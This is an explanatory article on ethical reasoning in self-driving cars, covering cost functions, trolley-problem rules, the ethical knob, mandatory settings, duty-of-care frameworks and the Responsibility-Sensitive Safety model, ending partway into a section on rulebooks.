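# Ethical reasoning in self-driving cars: crash-dilemma rules and reason-based frameworks

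## What a self-driving car decides, and what the dispute is about

A self-driving car drives without a human supervising it. Engineers usually classify vehicles on the Society of Automotive Engineers scale, which runs from level 0 (no automation) to level 5 (full automation). As Dong, Cappuccio and colleagues explain in *Why Autonomous Vehicles Are Not Ready Yet*, the driver has to keep watching the road at level 2, but at level 3 may look away and must take over only when the system requests it. At level 4 the driver can ignore the request, and at level 5 the car never issues one. Dong and colleagues reserve "autonomous" for levels 4 and 5, where the car does not depend on a human to correct it. Such cars are in commercial use. Waymo, an American operator of driverless taxis, had covered 200 million driverless miles by August 2026, as Axios reported in *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut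 to self-driving* (2026).

A human driver decides on the spot whether to squeeze past a cyclist, but a self-driving car's software decides by a procedure that engineers wrote or trained beforehand. The same procedure runs in every car of the fleet. This is why philosophers and engineers argue about whether it should include explicit ethical reasoning, and what form that reasoning should take.

### From sensors to a chosen path

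*Optimizing Passenger Comfort in Cost Functions for Trajectory Planning* (2018) divides planning a drive into three stages: finding a route to the destination, selecting a manoeuvre such as a lane change, and finding the best trajectory. A trajectory is one possible path for the next few seconds, with the car's position and speed at each moment. Software called the planner generates candidate trajectories and picks one, and it repeats this in every cycle of sensing, planning and moving.

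A self-driving car first has to perceive its surroundings. *Perceive, Predict, and Plan* (Sadat, Casas and colleagues, 2020) describes a research system that takes in the ten most recent sweeps of a lidar, a laser scanner that measures distances, over an area 140 metres long and 80 metres wide. The system combines these sweeps with a detailed map that shows lanes, crossings and the current colour of the traffic lights.

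A neural network uses these inputs to predict where road users will be. It divides the ground into 40-centimetre squares and estimates the probability that a vehicle, a bicycle or a pedestrian will occupy each square at eleven moments, from the present to five seconds ahead. Extra layers cover road users hidden from the sensors. Many other systems draw a box around each detected object and drop any object whose detection score falls below a threshold. Sadat and colleagues avoid the threshold for safety, because the planner would have no information about a pedestrian who scored just below it.

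The planner then needs a set of candidate trajectories. *RACP* (2024) describes a widely used method that varies the state in which a trajectory ends, so that the set includes holding speed, accelerating and yielding, as well as keeping the lane, changing it or nudging sideways. In *Task-Relevant Failure Detection for Trajectory Predictors in Autonomous Vehicles* (2022), the simulated car has three possible accelerations and five possible turning rates at each step, which makes 15 combinations. Over a two-second horizon, with the first action already fixed and three still open, this gives 15³ = 3,375 trajectories. An 18-core computer finds the best of them in under a quarter of a second. The hardest braking in that set is 2 metres per second squared, far gentler than an emergency stop. A planner can only pick from its candidates, so the choice of candidates settles some of what the car will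 do to other people before any scoring begins.

Next the planner rejects unacceptable trajectories. The method in *Safe planning and control under uncertainty for self-driving* (2020) compares each point of a trajectory with the predicted positions of obstacles at the same moment, discards every trajectory that overlaps one, and ranks the rest by a formula. In an emergency where every trajectory overlaps a person's predicted position, this kind of filter leaves nothing to rank, and the planner needs another rule.

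The planner ranks the trajectories with a formula called the cost function, which is usually a weighted sum of penalties. It picks the trajectory with the lowest total, the car begins to follow it, and the cycle starts again.

Developers differ in whether they keep these steps separate. According to Waymo's *Demonstrably safe AI for autonomous driving* (2025), a learned model generates the trajectories in the company's cars and a separate onboard layer verifies them. Waymo (2026) calls this layer non-negotiable and warns that a single network running from camera pixels to steering commands is hard to understand. Axios reports that Waymo's competitors increasingly rely on such end-to-end systems. An end-to-end network may contain no line of code that weighs a pedestrian's safety against a passenger's time. It still makes trade-offs of this kind when it drives closer to some people than to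 others, but nobody can easily identify them by inspecting the network.

### The trade-off inside the cost function

Two trajectories are enough to show what a cost function does to people. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a car approaches a pedestrian who is standing at the kerb. On trajectory A the car holds its speed, and the probability of hitting her is 1 in a million. On trajectory B it slows down, the probability falls to 0.2 in a million, and the passenger arrives four seconds later. The cost function has two penalties:

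$$\text{cost} = w_s \times \text{probability of collision} + w_t \times \text{seconds of delay}$$

Suppose the weight on delay, $w_t$, is 1, and the car chooses the trajectory with the lower weighted total. If the weight on collision, $w_s$, is one million, A's total is 1 and B's is 0.2 + 4 = 4.2, so the car holds its speed. If $w_s$ is ten million, A's total is 10 and B's is 2 + 4 = 6, so the car slows down. The choice changes at five million, where both totals are 5. An engineer who sets the weight there treats a collision with the pedestrian as equal to delaying the passenger by five million seconds, or about 58 days.

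No weight on a pedestrian's safety is neutral. A weight of zero ignores the pedestrian, while one so high that delay never counts would keep the car stopped whenever anyone was near. Every value in between trades one person's safety against another person's time, whether or not the engineer thought of it that way.

Real formulas have more parts and the same structure. In the system of Sadat and colleagues the total cost adds a safety part to a part for comfort, traffic rules and progress along the route. The safety part is

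$$f_o = \sum_t \sum_c \left[ w_c\, o_c(t, 0) + w_{cv}\, o_c(t, \lambda)\, v(t) \right]$$

Here $t$ runs over the moments of the trajectory and $c$ over the classes of road user. $o_c$ is the highest probability that a member of class $c$ occupies any of the ground the car would cover, $\lambda$ is a safety margin around the car, and $v$ is the car's speed. The first term adds cost for driving where somebody probably is, and the second for driving fast close to somebody. Each class has its own weights, so passing close to a pedestrian can add more cost than passing equally close to a parked van. Sadat and colleagues want this difference because a parked vehicle is unlikely to move and needs a smaller buffer. They do not subdivide pedestrians and cyclists by location or activity, because these are vulnerable road users, people without a vehicle's protection, and the car should be careful around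 them whatever they do. This choice about how to lay out a data structure is already an ethical position.

Published weights are rare enough that a research benchmark is worth a look. NAVSIM, a test for planners, grades each trajectory by a score that *PlanWAM* (2026) prints in full:

$$PDMS = NC \cdot DAC \cdot \frac{5\,TTC + 5\,EP + 2\,C}{12}$$

*NC* stands for causing no at-fault collision and *DAC* for staying on the drivable area. Both multiply the rest of the score, so a trajectory that fails either one scores zero. The other three terms form a weighted average, so a high score on one can offset a low score on another. Time to collision (*TTC*), which detects an imminent crash, and progress along the route (*EP*) each have a weight of 5, and comfort (*C*) has a weight of 2. A trajectory that scores zero on time to collision can still reach 7/12, the same maximum as one that makes no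 progress.

The multiplying factor covers only "at-fault" crashes, those for which the car is to blame, so somebody had to define blame to compute it. In the second version of the benchmark, the planner gets full marks on any item where the human driver in the recording scored zero. NAVSIM is a research tool, and it doesn't show what weights a commercial car uses. But such scores can be used to choose plans as well as grade them. *DriveFuture* (2026) describes a rule-based planner that computes the same score for its own candidates and picks the highest.

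Engineers do not have to choose the weights by hand. Sadat and colleagues train theirs on recordings of human driving, adjusting them until the trajectory the human took scores better than the alternatives, with extra penalties for collisions and traffic violations. The weights then come largely from the habits of the recorded drivers, which gives no reason to think they are fair. Some of the quantities being weighed are also hard to measure. *Generating Comfortable, Safe and Comprehensible Trajectories for Automated Vehicles in Mixed Traffic* (2018) lists the difficulty of expressing comfort and perceived safety as numbers among the basic challenges of the field, along with uncertain perception and uncertain prediction.

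### The trolley problem and three ethical theories

Much of the debate about emergencies borrows from a thought experiment in Foot (1967), *The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect*. Foot imagined the driver of a runaway tram who can only steer from one narrow track to another. Five men are working on one track and one man on the other, and the tram will kill anyone on the track it enters. Most people agree that the driver should steer towards the one. Foot compared the driver with a judge who can stop a riot, and so save five hostages, by framing and executing an innocent man. Most people are appalled by this, although it would also sacrifice one life to save five.

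Her explanation distinguishes negative duties not to injure people from positive duties to help them, which are generally weaker. The tram driver will injure somebody whatever he does, so his negative duties conflict and he should do the least injury he can. The judge's case is different because he would have to injure someone to help others.

Thomson (1985), in *The Trolley Problem*, thought Foot's account was incomplete. She replaced the driver with a bystander who can throw a switch. If the bystander does nothing, he kills nobody but lets five people die, so on Foot's account he ought to leave the switch alone. Thomson judged that he may throw it. Yet a surgeon may not kill one healthy patient and use his organs to save five. Strictly speaking, the trolley problem is the task of explaining why these verdicts differ. It remains unsolved. *Thomson's Trolley Problem*, an article on her later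 work, reports that she no longer thought she had been right to reject Foot's solution, and argues that this change of mind was a mistake. Writers on self-driving cars often use the name more loosely, for any forced choice about whom to hit.

Three families of ethical theory recur in the discussion. Utilitarianism holds that the right choice is the one that produces the most total well-being. It depends on aggregation, which means adding different people's burdens and benefits into one sum. Duty-based ethics, or deontology, denies that consequences alone determine which choices are right. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological Ethics* (2007) explains that the most familiar forms of deontology forbid some choices however good their consequences.

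In the philosopher T. M. Scanlon's version of contractualism, an act is wrong if it would break any set of principles that no one could reasonably reject. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contractualism* stresses that people can object only on their own behalf. Contractualists compare these objections individually, and many small ones generally do not add up to outweigh a single grave one. A reasonable person also withdraws an objection if every alternative would burden somebody else more heavily.

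An ordinary cost function partly resembles utilitarianism, since it adds penalties together regardless of who bears them. But the multiplying factors in the NAVSIM score work more like prohibitions, and a designer can weight one person's risk more heavily than another's.

### Two groups of proposals

Proposals for building ethics into the car fall broadly into two groups. The first is the dilemma-based rule set, a list of rules fixed in advance for choosing whom to spare when every option harms someone. Examples include "minimise the expected number of deaths" and "protect the occupants first". These rule sets usually draw on the trolley problem, though critics doubt that real crashes look much like it.

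A reason-based framework is a procedure that identifies the people a manoeuvre would affect, states what each could say for or against it, and weighs those points. A reason here is a consideration that counts for or against an action, not a mere preference. For example, ice on the road is a reason against driving fast, even if the passenger likes speed. A claim is what a road user is entitled to ask of the car, and a complaint is the claim of someone an option would burden.

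"Crash-dilemma rules" and "reason-based frameworks" are labels for groups of theories that mostly go by other names. The dilemma group includes utilitarian rules, duty-based rules and rules drawn from public surveys. In the reason-based group, contractualists write of complaints and of justifying an act to each person, while engineers prefer the term "human reasons", as in *A Framework for Human-Reason-Aligned Trajectory Evaluation in Automated Vehicles* (2025) and *A Framework for Ethical Decision-Making in Automated Vehicles through Human Reasons-based Supervision* (2025). Both papers deal with a car stuck behind a cyclist. *CARE Drive* (2026) uses the term "reason-responsiveness" and links it to meaningful human control. Meaningful human control requires that a system respond to the relevant human reasons (tracking) and that its actions be traceable to a person who understands it (tracing).

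The groups disagree more about procedure than about moral theory. Utilitarians and believers in strict duties can both write rule sets, and someone who weighs reasons case by case may well reach the same verdict a rule would have produced.

### The crossing case

Call the following emergency the crossing case. A self-driving car with one occupant is approaching a pedestrian crossing when a pedestrian steps out against the signal. The car cannot stop in time. To its left a cyclist is riding in accordance with the law, and to its right stands a parked van. The planner has three trajectories left, and each carries a probability of death for the three people involved:

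| Manoeuvre | Pedestrian | Cyclist | Occupant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brake in lane | 0.30 | 0 | 0 |
| Swerve left, towards the cyclist | 0.01 | 0.24 | 0.01 |
| Swerve right, into the parked van | 0.10 | 0 | 0.18 |

These numbers are invented, and no planner has such precise figures for a scene it has just perceived. An entry of 0.30 means that about thirty pedestrians would die in a hundred identical emergencies.

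The case uses probabilities because real crashes rarely match the certain death that trolley cases usually assume. Foot acknowledged this about her own example, noting that in real life the man on the track might find a foothold on the side of the tunnel and cling on. The car distributes risk, which for each person is the probability of a harm multiplied by its severity. The table covers only death, not injuries or property damage, so the severity is constant and the risks can be compared by their probabilities alone.

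The table also omits facts that many people consider important. The pedestrian ignored the signal, but has no protection against a car. The cyclist has no protection either, has done nothing wrong, and is in danger only if the car turns left. The occupant is protected by a crash-tested car and is the only one of the three who chose to travel in it. Braking leaves the danger with the pedestrian, who stepped into it, while swerving either way shifts part of it to someone else. Advocates of the different procedures disagree about which of these facts should count and how heavily to weigh them against the numbers.

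## Whether a car's ethical choices should be written in explicitly

Arguments about "ethical cars" often fail to separate three questions: whether a car's behaviour involves ethical choices, whether engineers should write those choices explicitly into its software, and who should make them. An engineer may accept that every car's planning software trades one person's safety against another's time and still think it a mistake to write a rule about whom to hit.

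The question about behaviour is the easiest to answer. No weight a car gives to the safety of the pedestrian at the kerb is neutral, and the same holds for crashes. *Automated Driving Without Ethics* (Evans, de Moura and colleagues, 2023) describes an earlier planner that gave every collision the same fixed penalty, whatever the car hit. Its designers wanted to keep ethical evaluation out of normal driving, but few people would call the planner neutral, because it treated hitting a cyclist as no worse than hitting a lorry.

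### Implicit and explicit ethical agents

In *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots*, Moor sorts machines by how ethics enters into what they do. An ethical impact agent is any machine whose actions have ethical consequences, intended or not. Even a digital watch qualifies if it helps its owner get to appointments on time. An implicit ethical agent has ethical considerations built into its design, usually for safety or security. Moor's examples include cash machines that check the balance before paying out and aircraft devices that warn pilots they are approaching the ground.

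An explicit ethical agent can identify ethical information in a variety of situations and work out a reasonable answer when principles conflict. Moor describes such an agent as acting from ethics, not merely in accordance with it. A full ethical agent, such as a normal adult human, also has consciousness, intentionality and free will. Moor thinks full agents are too ambitious a goal for roboticists for now, and that stopping at implicit agents is not ambitious enough.

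The cars described so far are implicit ethical agents. Sadat and colleagues gave pedestrians a wider buffer than parked vans, and the car keeps that distance without representing any reason for it. Adding a rule such as "spare the greater number" does not necessarily change this. If the software only looks up the rule and applies it, the car has a designed reflex, much like the cash machine. Engineers can therefore write an ethical rule in plain words, publish it, and install it in a car that does no ethical reasoning. Several objections to explicit encoding apply only to cars that reason about ethics, not to cars that simply follow a written rule.

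### The case for writing the choices down

If nobody specifies how a self-driving car should respond in an emergency, it still has some default response, which puts some people at risk and spares others. Nyholm (2018) points out in *The ethics of crashes with self-driving cars* that cars are heavy and fast, so even a road with no human drivers would see crashes that braking cannot prevent. Handing control to a person often doesn't help, because human reactions are too slow. He compares not programming cars for crashes to sending the Titanic out without lifeboats because it was "unsinkable".

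Supporters of this argument sometimes overestimate it. It shows that leaving a car's ethical choices unwritten is not neutral, but it doesn't show that a more elaborate rule would do better than braking in lane. Braking is also a response, and a manufacturer can adopt it without a theory of how to weigh one life against another.

A further argument is that engineers can choose calmly. Pan (2022), in *Autonomous cars*, a set of slides on work by the philosophers Jan Gogoll and Julian Müller, notes that nobody expects a human driver to follow a moral principle in a sudden emergency. A computer has no adrenalin and can take far more information into account. Its programmers also have months to think, and can ask cyclists and lawyers about a proposed rule. However, while most people would forgive a driver who swerved into a cyclist in panic, a company that decided in advance that its cars should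 swerve has to justify the decision to the cyclist's family.

The best argument for explicit rules is that outsiders can read them and object. A regulator can ask why a rule counts an occupant's life double, and a court can compare the rule with what the car did. Similarly, Moor thinks that because people often disagree about ethics, a robot's justifications are better evidence of its competence than a comparison of its decisions with human ones. An end-to-end network has no rules or justifications to read. Auditors can still run it through thousands of simulated scenes and record whom it endangers, which would reveal the pattern of its choices but not a justification for them.

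Manufacturers have a reason to avoid public scrutiny of their cars' ethical choices. At the Paris motor show in 2016, a Mercedes representative, Christoph von Hugo, said that the company's self-driving cars would always prioritise their owners. Nyholm recounts that this caused an outcry and that von Hugo retracted the statement, saying that journalists had taken him out of context and that Mercedes had made no such decision. The public could contest the policy only because somebody had stated it. A company that put the same priority into a numerical weight without announcing it would probably have faced less protest.

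### Whether the car has to be a moral agent

Evans and colleagues object to the idea that a machine could deliberate about ethics. Computers manipulate symbols by rules without grasping what the symbols stand for. Labeling an image "cat" does not give a machine knowledge of what a real cat is. They also argue that no one can reduce dignity or justice to a computation, or a social situation, with its past and future, to a list of parameters. They conclude that machines cannot make ethical decisions, and that people who see moral agency in them are projecting it.

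Moor answers a similar worry about consciousness by noting that a chess program plays well without being conscious, because it has the right information and processes it well. He also argues that people may need free will to resist temptation, but engineers could simply build a robot without temptations. The chess comparison is limited, though, because chess players agree on what counts as winning, while people disagree about the right choice in a crash.

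Wandmacher (2016), in *The Bright Line of Ethical Agency*, sides against Moor and argues that his "weaker" ethical agents are not agents at all.

Despite their paper's title, Evans and colleagues think engineers should write ethical rules into cars. They imagine a coffee machine that hands out drinks without waiting for a coin, and serves young men but never old women. The machine doesn't represent age or sex, but its customers can see the discrimination. They argue that anyone who puts such a "spontaneously acting" machine among people has to build in limits on what it may do to them.

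For cases in which the car cannot satisfy everyone's claim to safety, they want human experts to decide beforehand which facts matter morally and to write decision procedures based on them. One of their examples protects the passenger in an unavoidable collision unless doing so would kill another road user. Their own procedure, the Ethical Valence Theory, weights the claims of different road users. In this approach, people write the ethical choices in explicitly, and the machine does not understand them. If Wandmacher is right that the machine is not an agent, the people who wrote the rule are responsible for it, which gives them more reason to make it visible to others.

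### Whether the car knows enough

A car's sensors supply only some of the facts needed to apply an ethical rule. Moor thinks that computers' lack of common-sense knowledge is probably the most serious objection to robot ethics as a whole. The system of Sadat and colleagues does not estimate whether a pedestrian is a child, or whether she has seen the car and is about to jump back.

Even the risks are uncertain, and a small error in them can change which action a rule selects. Suppose that the car in the crossing case minimises the expected number of deaths. Braking gives a total of 0.30, swerving right 0.28 and swerving left 0.26, so the car swerves left, towards the cyclist. But suppose that the planner, working in a fraction of a second, estimated her risk at 0.24 when it was really 0.27. The true total for swerving left is then 0.29, and by the same rule the car should have swerved right,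 towards the van.

Defenders of explicit rules can answer part of this objection by writing rules that use only facts the car can observe. Evans and colleagues, for example, estimate a person's injury by multiplying the change in speed that the collision causes by a constant for the type of road user. A rule that ranked people by health, profession or criminal record would need far more information. Bracanović, in *No Ethics Settings for Autonomous Vehicles*, expects the public to find the collection of such data intimidating, especially if a learned algorithm used it in ways that nobody could explain. That is a good reason to reject detailed rules about personal traits, but not a rule about speed and vulnerability.

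A planner without an explicit ethical rule relies on the same doubtful estimates. But the uncertainty does support a rule that ignores small differences in estimated safety, such as one that has the car brake in its lane unless another option is clearly much safer.

### Avoiding the emergency instead

Many engineers think the discussion starts too late, at a point a self-driving car should never reach. In an interview reported in Caradisiac's *Les voitures autonomes ne choisiront jamais qui doit vivre et mourir* (2026), David Twohig, a former director at Waymo, said that journalists and philosophers discuss whether a car should save a mother and child or a group of ten people, but engineers do not. In his view, the car must never get into such a situation, because its designers built it to avoid one and, unlike a human, never to react too late. According to Caradisiac, Volvo Autonomous Solutions,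 which develops self-driving vehicles, also disputes the premise of the trolley problem.

Twohig is surely right about priorities, since a car that slows down before a crossing with a blocked view will probably save more people than any rule for the second after somebody steps out. But "must never" expresses a design goal, and designers sometimes fail to meet their goals. Evans and colleagues argue that in a busy city one unpredictable action can set off a chain of events that no future car could foresee. Their planner normally picks the action with the highest expected value, but if it predicts that every action will end in a collision, it compares the expected harm to each person instead. Two of its designers, De Moura and Chatila, work at French computing and robotics institutes, so Twohig's claim that engineers don't discuss such cases is too broad.

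A car could prevent nearly every emergency at crossings by driving through all of them at walking pace, but this would delay its passengers and everyone behind it. Somebody has to decide how much delay to accept for a pedestrian's safety, which is the same trade-off as in the cost function. A developer who follows Twohig's advice makes the ethical choice earlier, in ordinary traffic, where it affects far more journeys.

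### The tunnel problem and the ethical knob

In 2014 Jason Millar published a thought experiment called the tunnel problem, partly to raise the question of who should decide what a self-driving car does when a crash is unavoidable. The car is carrying a passenger along a single-lane mountain road towards a narrow tunnel when a child runs into the road, trips and blocks the entrance. The car can either hit and kill the child or swerve into the wall beside the tunnel and kill the passenger.

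Millar regards this as something like an end-of-life decision for the passenger, and he doubts that designers have the moral authority to make it for her. Nyholm reports Millar's view that a car should be a "proxy" for its user's ethical outlook. When the Open Roboethics Initiative polled readers on the case, 44 per cent wanted the passenger to decide, 33 per cent preferred lawmakers and 12 per cent preferred the designer or manufacturer.

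A passenger who chooses to hit the wall gives up her own life, much as a patient may refuse treatment. The comparison with end-of-life decisions fails if she chooses to drive on, because her authority over her own death does not include authority over the child's life.

Contissa, Lagioia and Sartor imagined an "ethical knob" that lets the passenger choose how the car weighs people's lives. The manufacturer is responsible for providing the choice and making sure the car follows it. The altruistic setting gives other people's lives more weight than the passenger's, the egoistic setting gives the passenger's life more weight, and the impartial setting weighs all lives equally.

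The knob was meant for cases of certain death, but it extends easily to risks, and in the crossing case each setting produces a different manoeuvre. On the egoistic setting the car brakes, because that reduces the occupant's risk to zero. On the altruistic setting it hits the van, because the combined risk to the pedestrian and cyclist is then 0.10, against 0.25 if the car swerves left and 0.30 if it brakes. On the impartial setting it swerves left, towards the cyclist, because that gives the lowest total risk, 0.26. The cyclist's safety therefore depends on which setting a stranger has chosen. Oddly, the egoistic setting gives the result many people would consider fair, because it leaves all the risk with the pedestrian who ignored the signal.

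Nyholm reports that the philosopher Patrick Lin called user-chosen settings a "terrible idea" because some people might choose them on racist grounds. This is a good objection to unlimited choice, but the knob only adjusts how much the passenger counts against everybody else. Nyholm suggests a middle ground in which general limits apply to every car and people may choose to be more altruistic within them. He adds that some choice might make it easier to hold users responsible for what their cars do.

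The knob also depends on the person in the car controlling its settings. Twohig expects that only companies will be able to get self-driving cars in the near future, because a car whose manufacturer takes full liability would cost private buyers too much. In a driverless taxi, the operator would set the knob unless a law gave that choice to the passenger.

### One mandatory setting

Gogoll and Müller argue that even selfish people should not want the knob, because it would create a prisoner's dilemma. In a prisoner's dilemma, each person does better by acting selfishly whatever the others do, but everyone does better if nobody acts selfishly than if everyone does.

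Pan presents their example, in which three people travel in two cars and each person is equally likely to be in either car. In one case, one car carries two people, the other carries one, and the occupants of one car have to die. If both cars minimise deaths, the car with one person gives way and one person dies. If both cars protect their own occupants, the expected number of deaths is 1.5, the same as if chance decided which car was lost. Each person's risk is therefore 1/3 when all cars minimise deaths and 1/2 when all cars protect their own occupants.

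Now let one of the three, Johanna, choose her setting separately. Assume that a harm-minimising car gives way only if it has fewer people in it, that a selfish car never gives way, and that chance decides when neither does. Her risk of death is:

| Johanna's setting | The others minimise harm | The others are selfish |
|---|---|---|
| Minimise harm | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Selfish | 1/6 | 1/2 |

Johanna's setting makes a difference only when she travels alone, which happens a third of the time. A harm-minimising car then gives way and kills her, while a selfish one gives her an even chance of surviving. The selfish setting therefore lowers her risk by 1/6 in both columns. If she alone switches to it, the risk to each of the other two rises from 1/3 to 1/2. The other two have the same reason to switch, and once they do, all three face a risk of 1/2, which is higher than at the start.

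In a passage Bracanović quotes, Gogoll and Müller propose that the government prescribe one setting for all cars: "Minimize the harm for all people affected!" They expect that without such a law, even well-meaning people would turn selfish once they noticed others taking advantage of them. This prediction fits surveys in which people want other people's cars to minimise harm but their own cars to protect them.

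The argument depends heavily on what happens when two selfish cars meet. Sell (2023), in *Ethical decision-making in autonomous vehicles*, a master's thesis in favour of mandatory settings, assigns points to the outcomes of two games. In the prisoner's dilemma, two selfish drivers get 4 points each, and a considerate driver who meets a selfish one gets nothing. In chicken, where two drivers race towards each other, two selfish drivers get nothing, and a considerate driver who meets a selfish one gets 4. If real emergencies are more like chicken, giving way to a selfish car is better than crashing into it, so selfishness is no longer the best choice whatever the other driver does. Sell also mentions higher insurance premiums or taxes for selfish cars, which would discourage the selfish setting without forbidding it.

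A more serious difficulty is that Gogoll and Müller assume everyone is equally likely to be in any position. In the example, a commuter who always drives alone faces a risk of 1 if all cars minimise deaths, because her car always gives way, and 1/2 if all cars are selfish. The mandatory setting is therefore not in her interest. Pedestrians and cyclists who never use a car don't fit the table either, because they have no setting to choose and nothing to offer in return for other people's restraint. The argument works for people who expect to occupy every position about equally often, but a government would need some other reason, such as fairness, to impose the rule on everyone else.

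Bracanović rejects both personal and mandatory ethics settings. He expects most personal settings to be selfish, so they would use other people merely as a means to the passenger's survival, and more people would die. A mandatory setting takes a life-or-death decision away from the individual and, in his view, treats some people as a means to saving others, like a surgeon who kills a patient for his organs. Even utilitarians usually condemn the surgeon, because people would become afraid to enter hospitals. Bracanović argues that a rule of sacrificing whoever is outnumbered would cause similar fear in more people, since almost everyone uses the roads. He admits that he has not shown this empirically. He also grants that a mandatory setting would save more lives than personal settings or no setting, but he prefers cars with no rule for choosing one life over another.

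His analogy fits the cyclist in the crossing case well. She is in no danger until the car turns towards her, and turning imposes a risk of 0.24 on her while lowering expected deaths by only 0.04. The analogy does not fit the pedestrian, who is already in danger.

Even a car without ethics settings would presumably brake in lane in the crossing case, and so would every other car of its kind. In practice, this is also a mandatory setting, which tells the car not to redirect the danger to somebody else. A government persuaded that all cars should behave alike could require that rule, or simply the traffic code, without accepting Gogoll and Müller's maxim.

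## Whether obeying the law and driving carefully is enough

Some engineers and lawyers think that traffic law and the duty of care already contain all the ethics a self-driving car needs. The duty of care is the legal obligation to take reasonable care not to harm other people. On this view, a car that obeys the traffic code and drives carefully has done everything that other road users can ask of it, even if it sometimes hits someone who steps into its path.

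### Driving as a social contract

Chris Gerdes, a mechanical engineer at Stanford, and collaborators at Ford developed the most detailed version of this position. Gerdes says in Stanford HAI's *Designing Ethical Self-Driving Cars* that the work grew out of the question of whether Ford's policy of always following the law applies to automated driving.

In *Exceptional Driving Principles for Autonomous Vehicles* (2022), D'Amato, Dancel, Gerdes and colleagues treat traffic law and the court decisions that interpret it as a social contract between road users, and a driver's ethical obligations as the duties in that contract. Nothing in American traffic codes or appeal decisions obliges a driver to minimise the total harm of a crash, so they conclude that a car has no such obligation either.

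The contract includes more than the traffic code. American courts recognise a defence of necessity, which lets a driver break a rule to prevent something worse. In Florida the danger must be real and imminent, the driver must not have caused it intentionally, there must be no other reasonable way to avoid it, and the harm avoided must outweigh the harm done. A Texas appeal court has also held that a driver commits no offence by leaving the lane if this is a prudent way to avoid a fallen branch or a cyclist who has strayed from the bike lane.

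D'Amato and colleagues derive a hierarchy of principles from this material. First, the car owes each road user a duty of care, and may not breach its duty to one person to resolve a conflict with another. Second, it may break a specific traffic rule to avoid or lessen an imminent collision, but only if no lawful manoeuvre would work, obeying would do greater harm, and nobody else's safety suffers. Otherwise, it must obey explicit rules. Where a rule calls for judgement, with a phrase such as "when safe to do so", the car may choose manoeuvres that keep traffic moving without unreasonable risk.

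One proposal turns the duty of care into software by defining an envelope around the car, the minimum distance it must keep from others. This distance varies with speed, road surface and the type of road user. If a pedestrian suddenly steps onto a two-lane road and the opposite lane is empty, the car crosses the double yellow line to avoid her. If another vehicle is coming, crossing the line would bring that vehicle inside the envelope, so the car stays in its lane and brakes as hard as it can, even though it will hit her.

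The result is the same in the crossing case. Swerving left would bring the cyclist into the envelope and swerving right would hit the van, so the car brakes in lane and leaves the pedestrian with a 0.30 risk of death. The probabilities don't affect this choice. The car would still brake if swerving left gave the cyclist a risk of only 0.01, as long as the swerve brought the car closer to her than the envelope allows.

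D'Amato and colleagues accept that their principles do not guarantee the best outcome. In return, the car never weighs one person's worth against another's, and a crash does not spread to people who had no part in it. Their claim that developers need no "endless philosophical debate" is too strong, because forbidding any breach of duty to one person for the sake of others is itself a duty-based ethical theory. They defend it by citing Thomson's 1985 article on the trolley problem, but Thomson judged that the bystander may turn the tram onto the one man, which their first principle would forbid.

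They also sensibly go beyond the law at one point. A driver who created an emergency may lose the necessity defence, but they think a car in that position should still break a traffic rule to avoid hurting someone, because that is the ethical outcome.

### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

The model traffic code in the United States requires a "reasonable and prudent" following distance, but a self-driving car's planning software needs a number. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a model from the driving-technology company Mobileye, provides one. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) presents RSS as a mathematical interpretation of the duty of care, based on five common-sense rules: never run into someone from behind, never cut in recklessly, treat right of way as something others give you, take care where you cannot see,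 and avoid any accident you can without causing another.

For the first rule, they calculate the shortest safe gap between a car and the car ahead:

$$d_{\min} = \left[ v_r\,\rho + \tfrac{1}{2}\,a\,\rho^2 + \frac{(v_r + a\rho)^2}{2\,b_r} - \frac{v_f^2}{2\,b_f} \right]_+$$

Here $v_r$ and $v_f$ are the speeds of the rear and front cars, and $\rho$ is the rear car's response time. The formula assumes the worst reasonable case, in which the front car suddenly brakes at its assumed maximum, $b_f$. The rear car may still be accelerating at up to $a$ during its response time, and then brakes at a rate of at least $b_r$. The first three terms give the distance the rear car covers before it stops, and the last subtracts the distance the front car covers. The plus sign means a negative result counts as zero.

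Suppose that both cars are travelling at 15 metres per second (54 km/h), the response time is half a second, $a$ is 2 metres per second squared, $b_r$ is 4 and $b_f$ is 8. These values are chosen for illustration. The rear car covers 7.5 + 0.25 + 32 = 39.75 metres before it stops and the front car covers about 14.1, so the safe gap is 25.7 metres. Different assumptions change the gap considerably:

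| Assumption | Safe gap |
|---|---|
| As above | 25.7 m |
| Response time of 1 second | 38.1 m |
| Front car brakes at no more than 6 m/s² | 21.0 m |
| Front car could stop instantly | 39.8 m |

If the gap becomes too short, the rear car must start braking within its response time and continue until the gap is safe again or it has stopped. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that a car that always does this never hits the car ahead, as long as the car ahead does not reverse or brake harder than assumed. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) reports a similar proof, checked with theorem-proving software, that cars following RSS do not collide in their direction of travel.

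The proof takes the assumed braking rate, $b_f$, as given. Raising it covers more of the ways the car ahead might behave, but makes driving more defensive and slows traffic. Choosing $b_f$ therefore means trading safety against time, as choosing the weights in a cost function does, so Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to set such values. They also reject driving so cautious that it never affects anybody else, because in most societies such a car would block traffic. *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) describes the model's line between assertive and aggressive driving as fundamentally social, since it depends on what a particular society accepts.

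Under RSS, the car in the crossing case is not responsible for hitting a pedestrian who steps out against the signal when the car is too close to stop. The fifth rule still requires an evasive manoeuvre if a safe one exists, but neither swerve is safe, so the car brakes. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues add that a car with a green light can approach at normal speed even if a pedestrian is waiting at the kerb.

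English courts have interpreted the duty of care more strictly. Santoni de Sio (2017), in *Killing by Autonomous Vehicles and the Legal Doctrine of Necessity*, cites a 2003 case in which a car hit a pedestrian who was crossing against the lights. The court held the pedestrian 80 per cent liable for his injuries, but it held the driver liable for the rest because a green light does not remove the need to keep a close lookout. A car can therefore follow RSS perfectly and still breach the duty of care that RSS is supposed to formalise.

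### Rulebooks

RSS defines careful driving, but a car also has to obey many other rules, and they sometimes conflict. In *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (2019), Censi, Slutsky and colleagues describe a method for ranking these rules, which they used at the self-driving company nuTonomy. Each rule is a function that scores every possible outcome, from zero upward, by how badly it violates the rule. A speed-limit rule, for example, might count the seconds spent above the limit. No outcome is forbidden outright, because the car still has to pick the least bad option when all of them are bad.

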